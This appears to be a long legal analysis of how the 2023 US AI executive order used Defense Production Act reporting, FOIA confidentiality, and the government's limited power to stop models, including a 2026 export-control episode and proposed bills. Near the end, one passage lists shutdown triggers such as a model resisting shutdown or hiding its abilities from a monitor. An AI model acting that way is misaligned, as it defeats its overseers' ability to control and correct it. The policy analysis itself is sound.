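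President Trump's revocation of the AI order had much less effect on secrecy. Section 705(d) does not require the order that prompted the survey to remain in force. A requester in 2026 could ask for the same records as one in 2024 and would face the same exemptions, as long as the DPA itself was in force.

### Exemption 4 and Exemption 1

FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from a person. It does not depend on the DPA and has no expiry date, so it would remain in force if the DPA lapsed.

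The leading case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much individual stores received each year from food stamps. The department first claimed Exemption 3 and lost, because the statute it cited did not cover that information. It then claimed Exemption 4, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* in 2019.

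The Supreme Court rejected lower courts' long-standing requirement of proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether information loses protection without such an assurance.

BIS promised in its rules to keep survey answers secret. Even if a court decided that section 705(d) did not meet Exemption 3, AI developers would still have relied on that promise when they gave BIS their reports. They would also have had to show that they normally kept the information private, which a lab that guarded its training plans and security measures could do easily.

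A court would probably consider safety test results "commercial", though a requester might dispute this. A company tests a model partly to decide whether and how to sell it, and the results describe the strengths and weaknesses of its main product. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit treated manufacturers' safety data on artificial eye lenses as commercial, partly because the manufacturers needed the data to get approval to sell the lenses. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers did not need approval to sell their models.

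The Trade Secrets Act adds to this protection indirectly. The Justice Department's *Significant New Decisions* (1987) summarizes a 1987 case in which the D.C. Circuit held that the Act is not an Exemption 3 statute. BIS therefore could not use it in place of section 705(d). But the court also held that the Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4, so the Act's criminal ban on disclosure would apply to any report that fell under that exemption.

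Exemption 1 protects properly classified records. Under Executive Order 13526, which governed classification when the first reports arrived, an official with classification authority had to identify the damage that disclosure could cause to national security. The information also had to be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control, and it had to fit a listed category. One category covers weapons of mass destruction, so officials could more easily classify their own analysis of a model's biological weapons tests than a company's description of its office security.

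The order also let officials classify a record after someone had requested it, but only one document at a time and with senior officials involved, so BIS could not have answered a request by classifying all the reports at once. Classification suits the most dangerous technical details, and Exemption 4 is a better fit for ordinary business information.

### One request

If a journalist had asked BIS in March 2025 for one developer's red-team report, the blank questionnaire, the number of companies that answered it and their names, BIS would have had to consider each item separately. FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

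A 1987 executive order would have required BIS to notify the developer before releasing any part of the red-team report that the company had marked as confidential business information. The developer would almost certainly have objected, and BIS would have refused the request under Exemption 4, probably citing section 705(d) as well. If BIS had decided to release the report anyway, the developer could have sued to stop it. The journalist might still have obtained passages that the company had already published, for example in the summary of safety tests that many developers release with a new model.

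BIS wrote the questions in the blank questionnaire rather than obtaining them from a company, so neither Exemption 4 nor section 705(d) covers them. The proposed reporting rule had already described the topics publicly. BIS could have withheld a question only under some other exemption, for example if officials had classified it because it revealed a particular weapons concern. The journalist would probably have received most or all of the form.

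The number of companies would probably not have been exempt either. A total reveals no company's plans, and Commerce had released totals in both *Kreps* and *Wisconsin Project*. But FOIA does not require an agency to create new records, so BIS could have declined to count the companies if no existing document stated the total. A better request would have asked for the cover letters or tracking sheet with the names blacked out, so that the journalist could count the entries.

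The companies' names are the hardest information to withhold. In *Lessner*, the court protected the names of export licensees, but only because the export clause covered all information about license applications. BIS could argue that section 705(d) covers the names of companies that answered the questionnaire, because each disclosed its identity in answering. The list of companies that received the questionnaire is harder to protect, because BIS chose them before any had replied.

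Exemption 4 is also less certain to protect company names. In a 2023 case over a request for the names of companies that supplied the federal government with an execution drug, the D.C. Circuit held that information must be commercial in itself, and that bad commercial consequences from its release are not enough. An AI developer would have a better argument than those suppliers, because appearing on BIS's list could reveal that it was planning a very large training run. That argument would be weak for a company that had already announced such a model. BIS would probably have had to release some names and withhold others.

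### The case for openness

The main argument for releasing more is that the reports concerned dangers to the public, but the public had no way to check what the government learned from them. If a developer had never tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, people outside the government had an interest in knowing that. FOIA supports this argument because it sets a strong presumption in favor of disclosure and requires the agency to prove that an exemption applies.

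Once information is confidential under Exemption 4, courts do not weigh the public interest in disclosure against the company's interest. In *Argus Leader*, Justice Breyer would also have required proof of genuine harm to the company's business, but only two other justices agreed. Since 2016, FOIA has required agencies to identify a foreseeable harm before withholding a record, unless the law prohibits disclosure. BIS would have relied on the Trade Secrets Act as that prohibition.

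A practical argument against publishing full reports is that companies expecting their worst results to become public could have tested less or written down less, since the order's interim wording did not require them to run any tests. This risk helps explain why trade groups wanted an explicit FOIA exemption.

Anonymized findings would have avoided most of these problems. For example, BIS could have reported that two of seven developers had not tested for self-replication. With so few companies, it would still have had to check that rivals could not work out which two. No exemption clearly stops an agency from releasing such a figure, but a FOIA request could not have forced BIS to compile it.

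The public has the strongest claim to rules that officials write themselves, because officials did not obtain them from a company and disclosing the criteria for a review need not reveal anything about a model. Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, filed FOIA requests in 2026 about the later federal framework for reviewing AI models, and it also sued. Its requests concerned how the government conducts reviews, so they raise different questions from a request for a developer's test results.

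The government could still try to classify parts of such a framework. It could also invoke Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations, to withhold drafts and advice. But Exemption 5 generally does not cover a policy once an agency has adopted it, and FOIA requires agencies to publish their policy statements even if nobody requests them. Documents negotiated between a company and the government are a harder case, and officials would have to separate the company's own information from the terms that bind the government. A developer's right to keep its test results private therefore gives officials little reason to hide the standards they use to judge those results.

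## What the reports could be used for

Officials could act on the reports while keeping them secret from the public. The Defense Production Act limits why the government may demand information much more tightly than how officials may use it afterward. BIS planned to use the reports to help defense suppliers obtain reliable and secure AI models and to prepare for hostile uses of AI. Critics argued that the Act did not allow the collection. There is no public evidence that officials used the reports for any of the planned purposes before Trump revoked the order.

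### The limits in section 705(a)

Information that the government demands under section 705(a) must be "necessary or appropriate" to administering the DPA. The U.S. Code leaves that judgment to the president, but BIS could not have used section 705 to collect information purely for copyright policy, for example. In 2003, Congress added a sentence to section 705 that expressly covers industry studies.

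Before sending out a survey, officials must also define its scope and purpose and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies both conditions to every survey through its regulations.

The order listed the subjects the reports had to cover, so their scope was easy to define. BIS also had little reason to worry about duplication in January 2024, but by that autumn the AI Safety Institute (AISI) was testing models under voluntary agreements with two leading developers. Either developer could have argued that BIS should not demand test results AISI already held. That argument would have excused the developer from only a small part of the report, because AISI's tests did not show how a company guarded its model weights or what it planned to train next.

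Once BIS had the answers, the main legal limit on how it could use them was the ban on disclosure in section 705(d). Section 705 does not limit officials to the purpose for which they collected the information, so an official who held red-team results for an industry study could also consult them when advising on export policy.

The reports could also be used for law enforcement, though BIS did not mention this. Suppose a developer advertised that its model had passed a safety test, but its report showed that the model had failed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices, and Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the FTC may have a deception case when a company falsely claims to follow a standard. BIS could probably have shared the report with the FTC, although this is untested,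 and nothing in section 705 would then have stopped the FTC from using it as a lead. Section 705 once gave immunity from prosecution to individuals who were compelled to give evidence after claiming the privilege against self-incrimination, but Congress removed that clause in 1970.

Officials' freedom to use the reports had limits. If BIS had demanded them mainly to help the FTC, a company could have argued that the industry study was a pretext and that the demand was unlawful.

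### Supplying the defense industry

In the Federal Register notice of its proposed reporting rule, BIS wrote that manufacturers already used AI to steer military aircraft, remove noise from intelligence signals and detect cyberattacks. It expected larger models to improve these products, so it wanted to make sure that US developers' models were available to defense suppliers.

BIS needed to know how many companies were developing dual-use foundation models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so, and what the models under development were like. Officials could then decide whether to stimulate development in general or support particular types of model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* interprets this as a hint of government funding.

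BIS did not name a law that would provide the money, but the obvious candidate is Title III of the DPA. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from a legal research institute, explains how Title III works. The government can offer subsidies, loans, loan guarantees and promises to buy a product, all paid for from a dedicated fund. The president must first determine that the product is essential to the national defense and that Title III is the cheapest and quickest way to fix a shortfall, and cannot delegate that decision. In 2023, Biden authorized Title III spending on printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging.

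Title III would have been hard to use for AI in general because it requires a shortfall. Mehra estimates that the AI market produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after Biden signed the order, which does not suggest a shortfall. A narrower one is easier to imagine. If the reports had shown that every large developer was building general-purpose assistants and none was building a model that could interpret radar signals on an aircraft without internet access, they could have supported a decision to fund such a model.

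Title III funding also gives the government some influence over the companies that accept it. According to LawAI, officials could attach conditions to a contract, for example to help them track a company's models. But the size of the fund would limit this influence, and companies that didn't want the money would not be subject to it.

### Choosing reliable and secure models

BIS also wanted to judge which models were good enough for defense products. An unreliable model in a weapon or vehicle could cause accidents that injure or kill people, and an enemy might be able to disable or manipulate a poorly protected one. BIS asked how companies trained their models to respond to different inputs, how they tested them, and what cybersecurity measures, staff and practices they had.

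The government would not have needed the DPA to act on these answers, because it can choose what it buys and write security requirements into its contracts. If a developer reported that it stored a model's weights on poorly protected servers, the Defense Department could have refused to buy a missile guidance system built on that model. The department could not have used the report to make the developer protect the weights better for its commercial customers.

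The rule would have been less useful for this purpose than BIS suggested, because it applied only to training runs above a threshold that almost no existing model had reached. Defense suppliers were already using smaller models, which developers would not have had to report. The reports would have helped officials choose among future models.

### Preparing for hostile use

BIS wanted the red-team results because foreign adversaries or terrorists might use powerful models to develop weapons. If the results showed that a model made it easier to build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, officials could decide whether to invest in countermeasures.

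Title III of the Defense Production Act offers a closer precedent for spending on biological defenses than for funding AI development. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Defense Department used it to award $133 million for N95 mask production and $138 million for the vaccine supply chain. A report that a new model could guide a non-expert through making a pathogen might have supported similar spending before an attack. The president would still have had to find a shortfall in masks or vaccines, but not in AI.

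BIS also wanted to ensure that developers had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse, but it did not explain how. One possibility was section 708 of the DPA, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives the companies a defense against antitrust lawsuits. LawAI suggests that developers could use such agreements to share information about dangerous capabilities or adopt common safety standards. BIS could have used the reports to see which companies needed to take part. The companies would have had to share test results with each other directly, since section 705(d) would have stopped BIS from passing one developer's report to its competitors.

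### How the reports differed from an ordinary survey

BIS has run nearly 100 industry surveys in 30 years, usually at another agency's request. Its survey of the US microelectronics industry, which Congress ordered, is a good comparison because it was also mandatory and also relied on section 705. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* describes that survey, and the notice of the proposed rule gives the matching details for AI:

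| | Microelectronics survey | Proposed AI reporting rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | About 1,000 | Between zero and 15 |
| Frequency | Once | Every quarter |
| Estimated work | 16,000 hours in total | 5,000 hours a year in total |
| Subjects | Suppliers, finances, staff, research, foreign dependence | Training plans, security, model weights, red-team results |
| Product | A report to Congress, with only aggregate data made public | No study or publication announced |

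If 15 AI developers had reported, each would have spent about twenty times as long on its reports in a year as a microelectronics company spent on its single survey.

More importantly, an ordinary survey mostly describes an industry, while the AI reports had to describe named companies and, in many cases, their unreleased products. BIS can tell Congress that many chip companies depend on one foreign supplier without naming the companies. But to choose a secure model for a defense product, it would have needed to know which company had built the model and how well that company protected it.

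This could also have affected how candidly companies answered. On its web page for some ordinary surveys, BIS promises that answers will not affect a company's eligibility for government funding. BIS planned to use the AI answers to decide where support was needed and which models were suitable for defense work. A developer that hoped to sell to the Defense Department would have had a reason to describe its security as favorably as it honestly could. BIS could have reduced this problem by asking for the original test records instead of summaries.

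### The objection that the Act is about production

Republican officials and free-market groups argued that BIS had no authority to collect the reports. In February 2024, Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes led a letter from 20 states to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The states argued that the DPA lets the president order the production of military materials but not supervise the development of a new technology. At a House Oversight subcommittee hearing the next month, chairwoman Nancy Mace called the use of the DPA "quite frankly, illegal" (*White House Overreach on AI*, 2024).

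Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC, made the argument most fully at the same hearing. He said the government normally uses section 705 to find out where to spend Title III money on production, whereas the order would discourage production by adding requirements for the largest models. He also argued that the Act is an emergency power, and that there was no AI emergency or shortage. The order's "ongoing" duties had no end date, which he took as a sign that the administration had no particular emergency in mind.

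In June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte told Raimondo in Congress that the developers had nothing to do with the defense supply chain, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). Raimondo replied that modern defense technology includes AI, semiconductors, data centers and drones as well as tanks and missiles. The foundation, which opposes broad emergency powers, objected that she had not identified any shortage. That October, it asked BIS to withdraw the proposed rule (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2024).

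The Act supports Raimondo more than the critics acknowledged. It defines "national defense" to include military production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, along with "any directly related activity". The 1950 definition was much narrower, covering military and atomic energy operations. According to Mehra, Congress later added energy production, emergency preparedness and, after September 11, 2001, critical infrastructure, which includes computer systems. As Nicastro (2024) told a House committee, each broader definition also widened the purposes for which the government can use the Act.

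Section 705 does not require an emergency. According to language Mehra quotes, the Act aims to meet defense needs in peacetime as well as during a mobilization or national emergency. The 2003 sentence on industry studies does not require a shortage either, which makes sense because officials often need a survey to find out whether there is one.

Chilson's claim that the order mentioned no risk to supply is also doubtful, because the order's stated purpose was to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", a phrase Chilson quoted. The Act covers the supply of services as well as materials, so AI does not fall outside it merely because software is intangible.

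Mehra's objection is more careful. She accepts that the president could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. But she argues that the government would have to show a concrete connection to defense capabilities, identify specific threats and tie its demands to tangible defense needs. She bases the first requirement on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a D.C. Circuit decision about an order President Clinton issued under a broadly worded procurement law. In her view, the court required a clear link between the order and the law's purposes.

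The government would have had a good case for most of section 4.2(a) under Mehra's test. A foreign military could use stolen weights, and a model that finds software vulnerabilities could help it attack US power grids. The hardest item to justify was BIS's catch-all for other information on safety and reliability. If BIS had used that item to ask whether a model discriminated against job applicants, the agency would have struggled to show a connection to national defense.

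Mehra also suggests that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. The economic part of this argument is weak. BIS estimated that the reports would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, which would cost about $207,500 at the $41.50 an hour that BIS used for microelectronics workers, and only about $1 million at five times that wage. Mehra worries about larger indirect costs, such as delays to new products, but the rule did not require a company to wait for BIS before releasing a model.

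Some officials' explanations strengthened the critics' case. In December 2023, the Commerce adviser Saif Khan told a House committee that the government needed to understand models that might raise national security concerns, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). He called the reports "really just an information gathering exercise", which answered the fear that companies would need permission to release models but left unclear which DPA program needed the information. BIS did not publish its detailed argument about defense suppliers until September 2024, more than seven months after sending out the first survey.

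The objections that AI is not an emergency and that the DPA covers only production are "legally dubious", according to LawAI, but it also calls the government's use of section 705 unusual. BIS had last assessed the US AI industry in 1994, and its earlier surveys were one-time assessments. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that collecting industrial data from companies in peacetime was intrusive, although his opinion did not change the law.

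No court decided the question. LawAI knew of no lawsuit by mid-2024, and there is no sign that anyone sued before Trump revoked the order. The companies that received the survey had the clearest right to challenge it, but several of them had already promised the White House that they would share safety information. Senator Mike Rounds said Republicans would rather deal with the issue through legislation. The U.S. Code lists no amendment to section 705 since 2003, so Congress has neither approved nor prohibited this use of it.

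BIS probably had the authority to collect most of what the order listed, though a standing duty to report was more open to legal challenge than a single survey. Critics were right that the order could serve as a precedent. In February 2026, after reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the DPA against the AI developer Anthropic, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) wrote that Biden's order "cuts both ways" for the company. The order makes it harder to argue that the DPA has nothing to do with AI. But Biden had used only the power to gather information, whereas Hegseth was apparently threatening to use the much stronger powers in Title I.

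### Evidence for later policy

The reports could also have helped the government decide whether AI needed new rules. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, made this case in its 2024 report on models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence either to restrict such models or to rule out restricting them later. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. In a footnote, it named the section 4.2(a) reports as a step toward better evidence.

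Most of the information would have come from companies that do not release their weights, but NTIA considered it relevant to open models because they tend to catch up with closed ones. It called the time this takes the "policymaking runway". Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the government may be unable to remove a dangerous capability from circulation, so any restriction has to be in place before release.

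Suppose a developer found on April 16 that its closed model could write working attacks on common software, and that open models were nine months behind. Officials would have until about mid-January to respond before open models caught up. Under the proposed reporting rule, the developer's next notice would have been due on July 15, and it would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions. BIS might not have seen the test result until mid-August, with five months left. Quarterly reports would still have been more useful than the annual ones the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted, which could have arrived after open models had caught up.

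The reports would have been less useful for deciding where to set the reporting threshold. The order required Commerce to update it, and NTIA warned that computing power and model size become less reliable guides to a model's capabilities as methods improve. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, for example, beat the company's older 70-billion-parameter model on several benchmarks. BIS planned to collect reports only on models above the threshold, so it would have needed outside research or a separate survey to learn whether smaller models had become dangerous.

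Confidentiality would also have made the reports harder to use as evidence for regulations. An agency normally has to show the public the evidence behind a regulation, and BIS could not publish a developer's test results without a national defense determination. Officials could have used the reports to decide what to investigate and then repeated the most important tests themselves, or asked the developer for permission to publish its results.

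Mehra sees this use as a reason to doubt that the collection was lawful, because she thinks the reports were better suited to preparing future regulation than to supplying the military. NTIA's footnote partly supports her view, but it does not show why BIS collected the reports. BIS could lawfully collect information for a defense study and let other officials learn from it. Its legal position would have been much weaker if a company could show that BIS never intended to carry out a study.

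### What officials did with the reports

In an October 2024 announcement, the Commerce Department confirmed that companies had filed reports but did not mention any decision officials had made using them. The department also described AISI's tests of new models, which it said took place under voluntary agreements, but it did not say whether AISI had seen the reports.

The clearest documented use of the reports was administrative. BIS called the January 2024 survey a pilot for the proposed reporting rule and planned to excuse companies from repeating what they had already reported. It made little visible use of the answers in its notice of the rule, and cited public research by Epoch AI to support its statement that the threshold exceeded almost all existing models. BIS may only have been cautious, since it could not quote confidential reports.

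BIS appears not to have published a study of the AI industry based on the survey, and officials do not appear to have linked any Title III award or defense purchase to it. There is also no public sign that BIS gave the reports to another agency or that the Under Secretary made a determination to release them. Officials may have used the reports in internal briefings or classified work, so it is impossible to tell from public sources whether they influenced any decision before January 2025.

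## Why the reports gave no power to approve or stop a model

The 2023 order made developers tell the government about their models, but neither the order nor section 705 let any official forbid a training run or a release. A developer that reported a dangerous model fully and on time had met its whole obligation and could have released the model the same day. To stop the release, officials would have needed another law, most likely Title I of the Defense Production Act, export controls or emergency economic powers, each of which required a further legal step. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took such a step with an export control letter that led the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw two models.

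### Reporting, licensing and halting

Five kinds of dealing between a company and a government are easy to confuse:

- Notification tells the government that a company is doing something or plans to do it.
- Reporting gives the government details, such as test results or security measures.
- Approval is a government decision that an activity may go ahead. Where approval is optional, a company that proceeds without it breaks no law.
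- Licensing makes approval compulsory, so the activity is illegal until the government agrees. US law treats new medicines this way.
- Halting is an order to stop something already under way.

A company that needs a license has to wait while officials decide. If officials can only halt a product, the company can keep selling it until they act, so a slow agency leaves a dangerous product on the market.

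The proposed reporting rule required both notification, through quarterly emails, and reporting, through answers to BIS's questions. The January 2024 survey required only reporting. Neither required BIS's approval for a model or gave BIS a way to stop one.

### What the law punished

Section 705(c) makes it a crime to willfully do what the section prohibits or willfully fail to do what it requires. The paragraphs before it, as the U.S. Code prints them, require people to supply information, keep records, admit inspectors and testify. They do not limit what a company may build or sell. A developer that refused to answer BIS therefore risked a fine or prison. A developer that answered honestly and then released a model it knew to be dangerous committed no offense under the Act. (Lying to BIS would have been a crime under the general federal law on false statements.)

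The government's power to punish companies for not responding was also limited, because the Paperwork Reduction Act bars penalties for ignoring a questionnaire that needs a control number from the Office of Management and Budget but lacks a valid one. BIS planned to rely on the number that already covered its industrial base surveys.

Section 706 lets the president ask a court for an injunction against a person who has violated the Act or is about to, and the court must grant one if the president makes the case. If a developer ignored BIS's questions, a judge could order it to answer and punish further refusal as contempt. But releasing a model did not violate the Act, so a court could not block the release under section 706.

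Because section 706 also mentions "other" orders, a government lawyer might have asked the judge to block the release until the developer filed its report. That would have been a strained reading of the section, and it would only have delayed the release, since the developer could have ended the order by filing.

BIS also could not use paperwork to delay training. The proposed rule published in the Federal Register let BIS return an incomplete answer for correction as often as necessary, but the developer could continue training throughout.

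### A dangerous model on the reporting calendar

Suppose the proposed rule had taken effect, and a developer planned to start training a very large model on October 1. In the table, BIS sends its questions on the day each notice arrives, and the developer takes its full 30 days to answer.

| Date | Event | What BIS would learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 15 | Quarterly notice | The developer plans a run above the threshold |
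| May 15 | Answers due | Training plans and security measures, but no test results |
| October 15 | Quarterly notice | The run has begun |
| November 30 | Training ends | Nothing yet |
| December 20 | Tests show that the model gives non-experts serious help with biological weapons | Nothing yet |
| January 15 | Quarterly notice | The run took place in the last quarter |
| February 14 | Answers due | The test results |

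BIS would have learned of the run five and a half months before it began, but would not have learned of the danger until eight weeks after the developer did. The rule set its deadlines by the calendar, and neither a bad test result nor a release triggered a new one. If the developer had released the model on January 5, BIS would have read the results 40 days after the release.

Officials could have shortened the wait, because Section 705 does not limit BIS to quarterly questions. BIS could have asked the developer in May for the planned test date, then sent a separate demand in December for the results. But the proposed rule did not commit BIS to do this, so it would have had to act on its own initiative.

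Once the results arrived, officials would have had these choices:

- BIS staff could ask for clarification, demand the original test records or take sworn testimony from the researchers.
- The Secretary of Commerce could call the company's chief executive and ask for a delay or stronger safeguards.
- The Under Secretary could warn the public after making a national defense determination under section 705(d).
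- The Defense Department could refuse to buy the model, and the president could use Title III to fund masks or vaccines.
- BIS could probably share the results with other agencies, and the AI Safety Institute could ask to test the model itself.

Several of these steps could have put real pressure on a developer, since few companies would want to release a model after the government had publicly linked it to biological weapons. But a developer could lawfully have refused every request.

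The timing would have been worse for a model that a company trained and released between two quarterly reporting dates. Suppose the company decided on April 20 to train a model, trained it from May 1 to June 20 and released it on July 8. The April 15 notice would not have mentioned the model because the company had not yet planned it. BIS would have first heard of it on July 15, a week after the public did, and would have received the test results by August 14.

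Such a schedule was physically possible. A run of 10^26 operations over 50 days needs about 2.3 × 10^19 operations per second, roughly a quarter of the theoretical maximum of a cluster at the reporting threshold. BIS would probably have known that the cluster existed, since the developer had to report that too. The gap would still have been uncommon, because companies usually plan runs of this size well ahead and the rule covered plans for the next six months. A more likely gap is further training that gave an existing model a new ability, since training that used fewer than 10^26 operations would probably not have required its own notice.

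### Title I of the Defense Production Act

A defender of the order could reply that the reports did not need to come with a power to approve or stop a model, because once officials knew about a danger, they could have acted under some other law.

Title I of the same Act was the obvious place to look for a power to approve or stop a model. Section 101 lets the president require companies to fill national defense contracts before their other orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities as needed to promote the national defense. A priority order could have delayed a commercial model by claiming the developer's computing capacity for military work. It could not have forbidden the release, because a company that has filled the government's order may sell to everyone else.

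Allocation comes closer to a power to stop a model, because it lets the government decide who receives something. In principle, officials might have allocated data center capacity away from a training run. But section 101 restricts the use of these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot be met otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Those findings suit a shortage of steel, but they fit badly when officials want to keep a model off the market because it is dangerous. A finished model is also not scarce in the way steel can be, because copies cost almost nothing to make.

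To block a model's release, the president would have needed to make a finding or issue an allocation order, and probably both, on a legal theory that no court had accepted for AI. If the president had issued a valid order, section 706 would have become useful, because releasing the model in defiance of the order would have violated the Act.

### Export controls and emergency economic powers

BIS was better placed to use export controls, since it already ran them. Export controls are a licensing power, but only over exports. They could have stopped a company from sending model weights abroad, or from giving them to a foreign employee in the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's home country. They would not have stopped the company from training the model or selling access to it within the United States.

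BIS's control list had no entry for model weights in 2024. BIS added one in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and did not enforce it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the regulations exempt software that its owner has already distributed widely, so a developer that posted its weights online could have argued that the controls no longer applied.

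BIS could also have acted without a listing, by writing to one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a license for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often done this to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such an "is informed" letter would have suited the biological weapons model in the example, but BIS would still have had to explain which exports it was concerned about.

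The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is broader in one way, because it covers financial transactions and property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury Department has used it to ban certain cloud services for Russia. But the president must declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, or rely on an emergency already declared. The Harvard essay finds one existing order, on foreign threats to information technology, a poor fit because it deals with imports and requires officials to identify foreign adversaries. IEEPA also bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. An IEEPA order could plausibly have cut off customers in hostile countries, but it would have been a weak basis for stopping a release to Americans.

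### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could have access. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, adds that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

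This was legally an export licensing requirement, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the public got Fable 5 back after 18 days.

The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which was in force throughout the 2023 order, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A BIS regulation, 15 CFR 744.22, lets the agency require a license where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither is related to section 705, so BIS could have used a developer's report only as evidence.

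Lawyers questioned whether the grounds supported so broad a ban. A rule about military intelligence in named countries is an odd basis for excluding a Canadian office worker. Mayer Brown also cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as something other than an export. Fable's customers never receive its weights or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

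Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's legal framework plausible on its face. Export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology even if the model itself did not. The Harvard essay gives another argument for the government, that a foreign lab can copy some of a model's abilities by training on large numbers of its answers, but doubts that this makes ordinary access an export.

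A customer sued on June 23, and the department lifted the controls about a week later, which left a court little time to rule. DW reported that Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic made security commitments. The episode shows that BIS could take a widely used model offline, but it is much weaker evidence that BIS could do so lawfully, especially for a model that the company offered only to Americans.

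The government had not learned of the problem from a mandatory report. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model before resorting to export controls. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. As in the calendar example, officials could ask questions and try persuasion, but here they could also use export controls when persuasion failed.

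### What a power to refuse would have required

A Senate bill would have given the Commerce Department explicit power to approve or stop a model. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, 2024, about a month before Trump revoked the AI order. The bill cites testimony that the government "may lack authorities" to respond to extreme risks from the most capable general-purpose models (U.S. Senate, 2024). It died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

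It would have created a new office in the department, with its own Under Secretary and an authorized budget of $50 million. The office would have designed tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, each with a baseline (what a person could do without the model) and a standard rubric for judging the results. Developers would have had to run the tests and submit the results before deployment. The Under Secretary could then have taken up to 90 days to review them and prohibited deployment if the developer had not reduced the risks enough.

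In the calendar example, a developer that filed its findings on December 22 would have had an answer by late March. If the Under Secretary refused, the developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, with 90 days allowed for either. The bill did not mention review by a judge, although general administrative law might have provided it. This could have mattered because a court that treated AI models as speech would expect a licensing law to include clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge.

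S. 5616 fell short of a licensing law because it prohibited deploying a model only after the Under Secretary had refused it, and the government could choose whether to review a model. The text did not expressly require developers to wait during the 90 days, so regulations on timing would have had to settle that. Its definition also covered only models accessible to users in the United States, which is awkward for a test that has to take place before users have access. The bill gave no power to stop training.

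Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, took the other approach in a bill they introduced in July 2026. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain incidents. These include a model resisting a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through behavior its developer did not intend.

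| | Reports under the 2023 order | S. 5616 | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What starts the process | A training run or cluster above a threshold | A plan to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | An incident outside testing |
| What officials can demand | Information | That the developer not deploy the model | Proportionate action, up to a shutdown |
| How a company can object | No special procedure | New review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce | Petition to the Secretary of Homeland Security, then the D.C. Circuit |
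| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and one year in prison | $1 million a day, and ten years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model | $20 million a day for disobeying an order |

S. 5616 would have let officials refuse the biological weapons model because of the December tests. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes whatever happens in red-team tests or other structured testing, so the December results alone would not have justified an order, and officials would have had to wait until something went wrong after release.

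### Voluntary review in 2026

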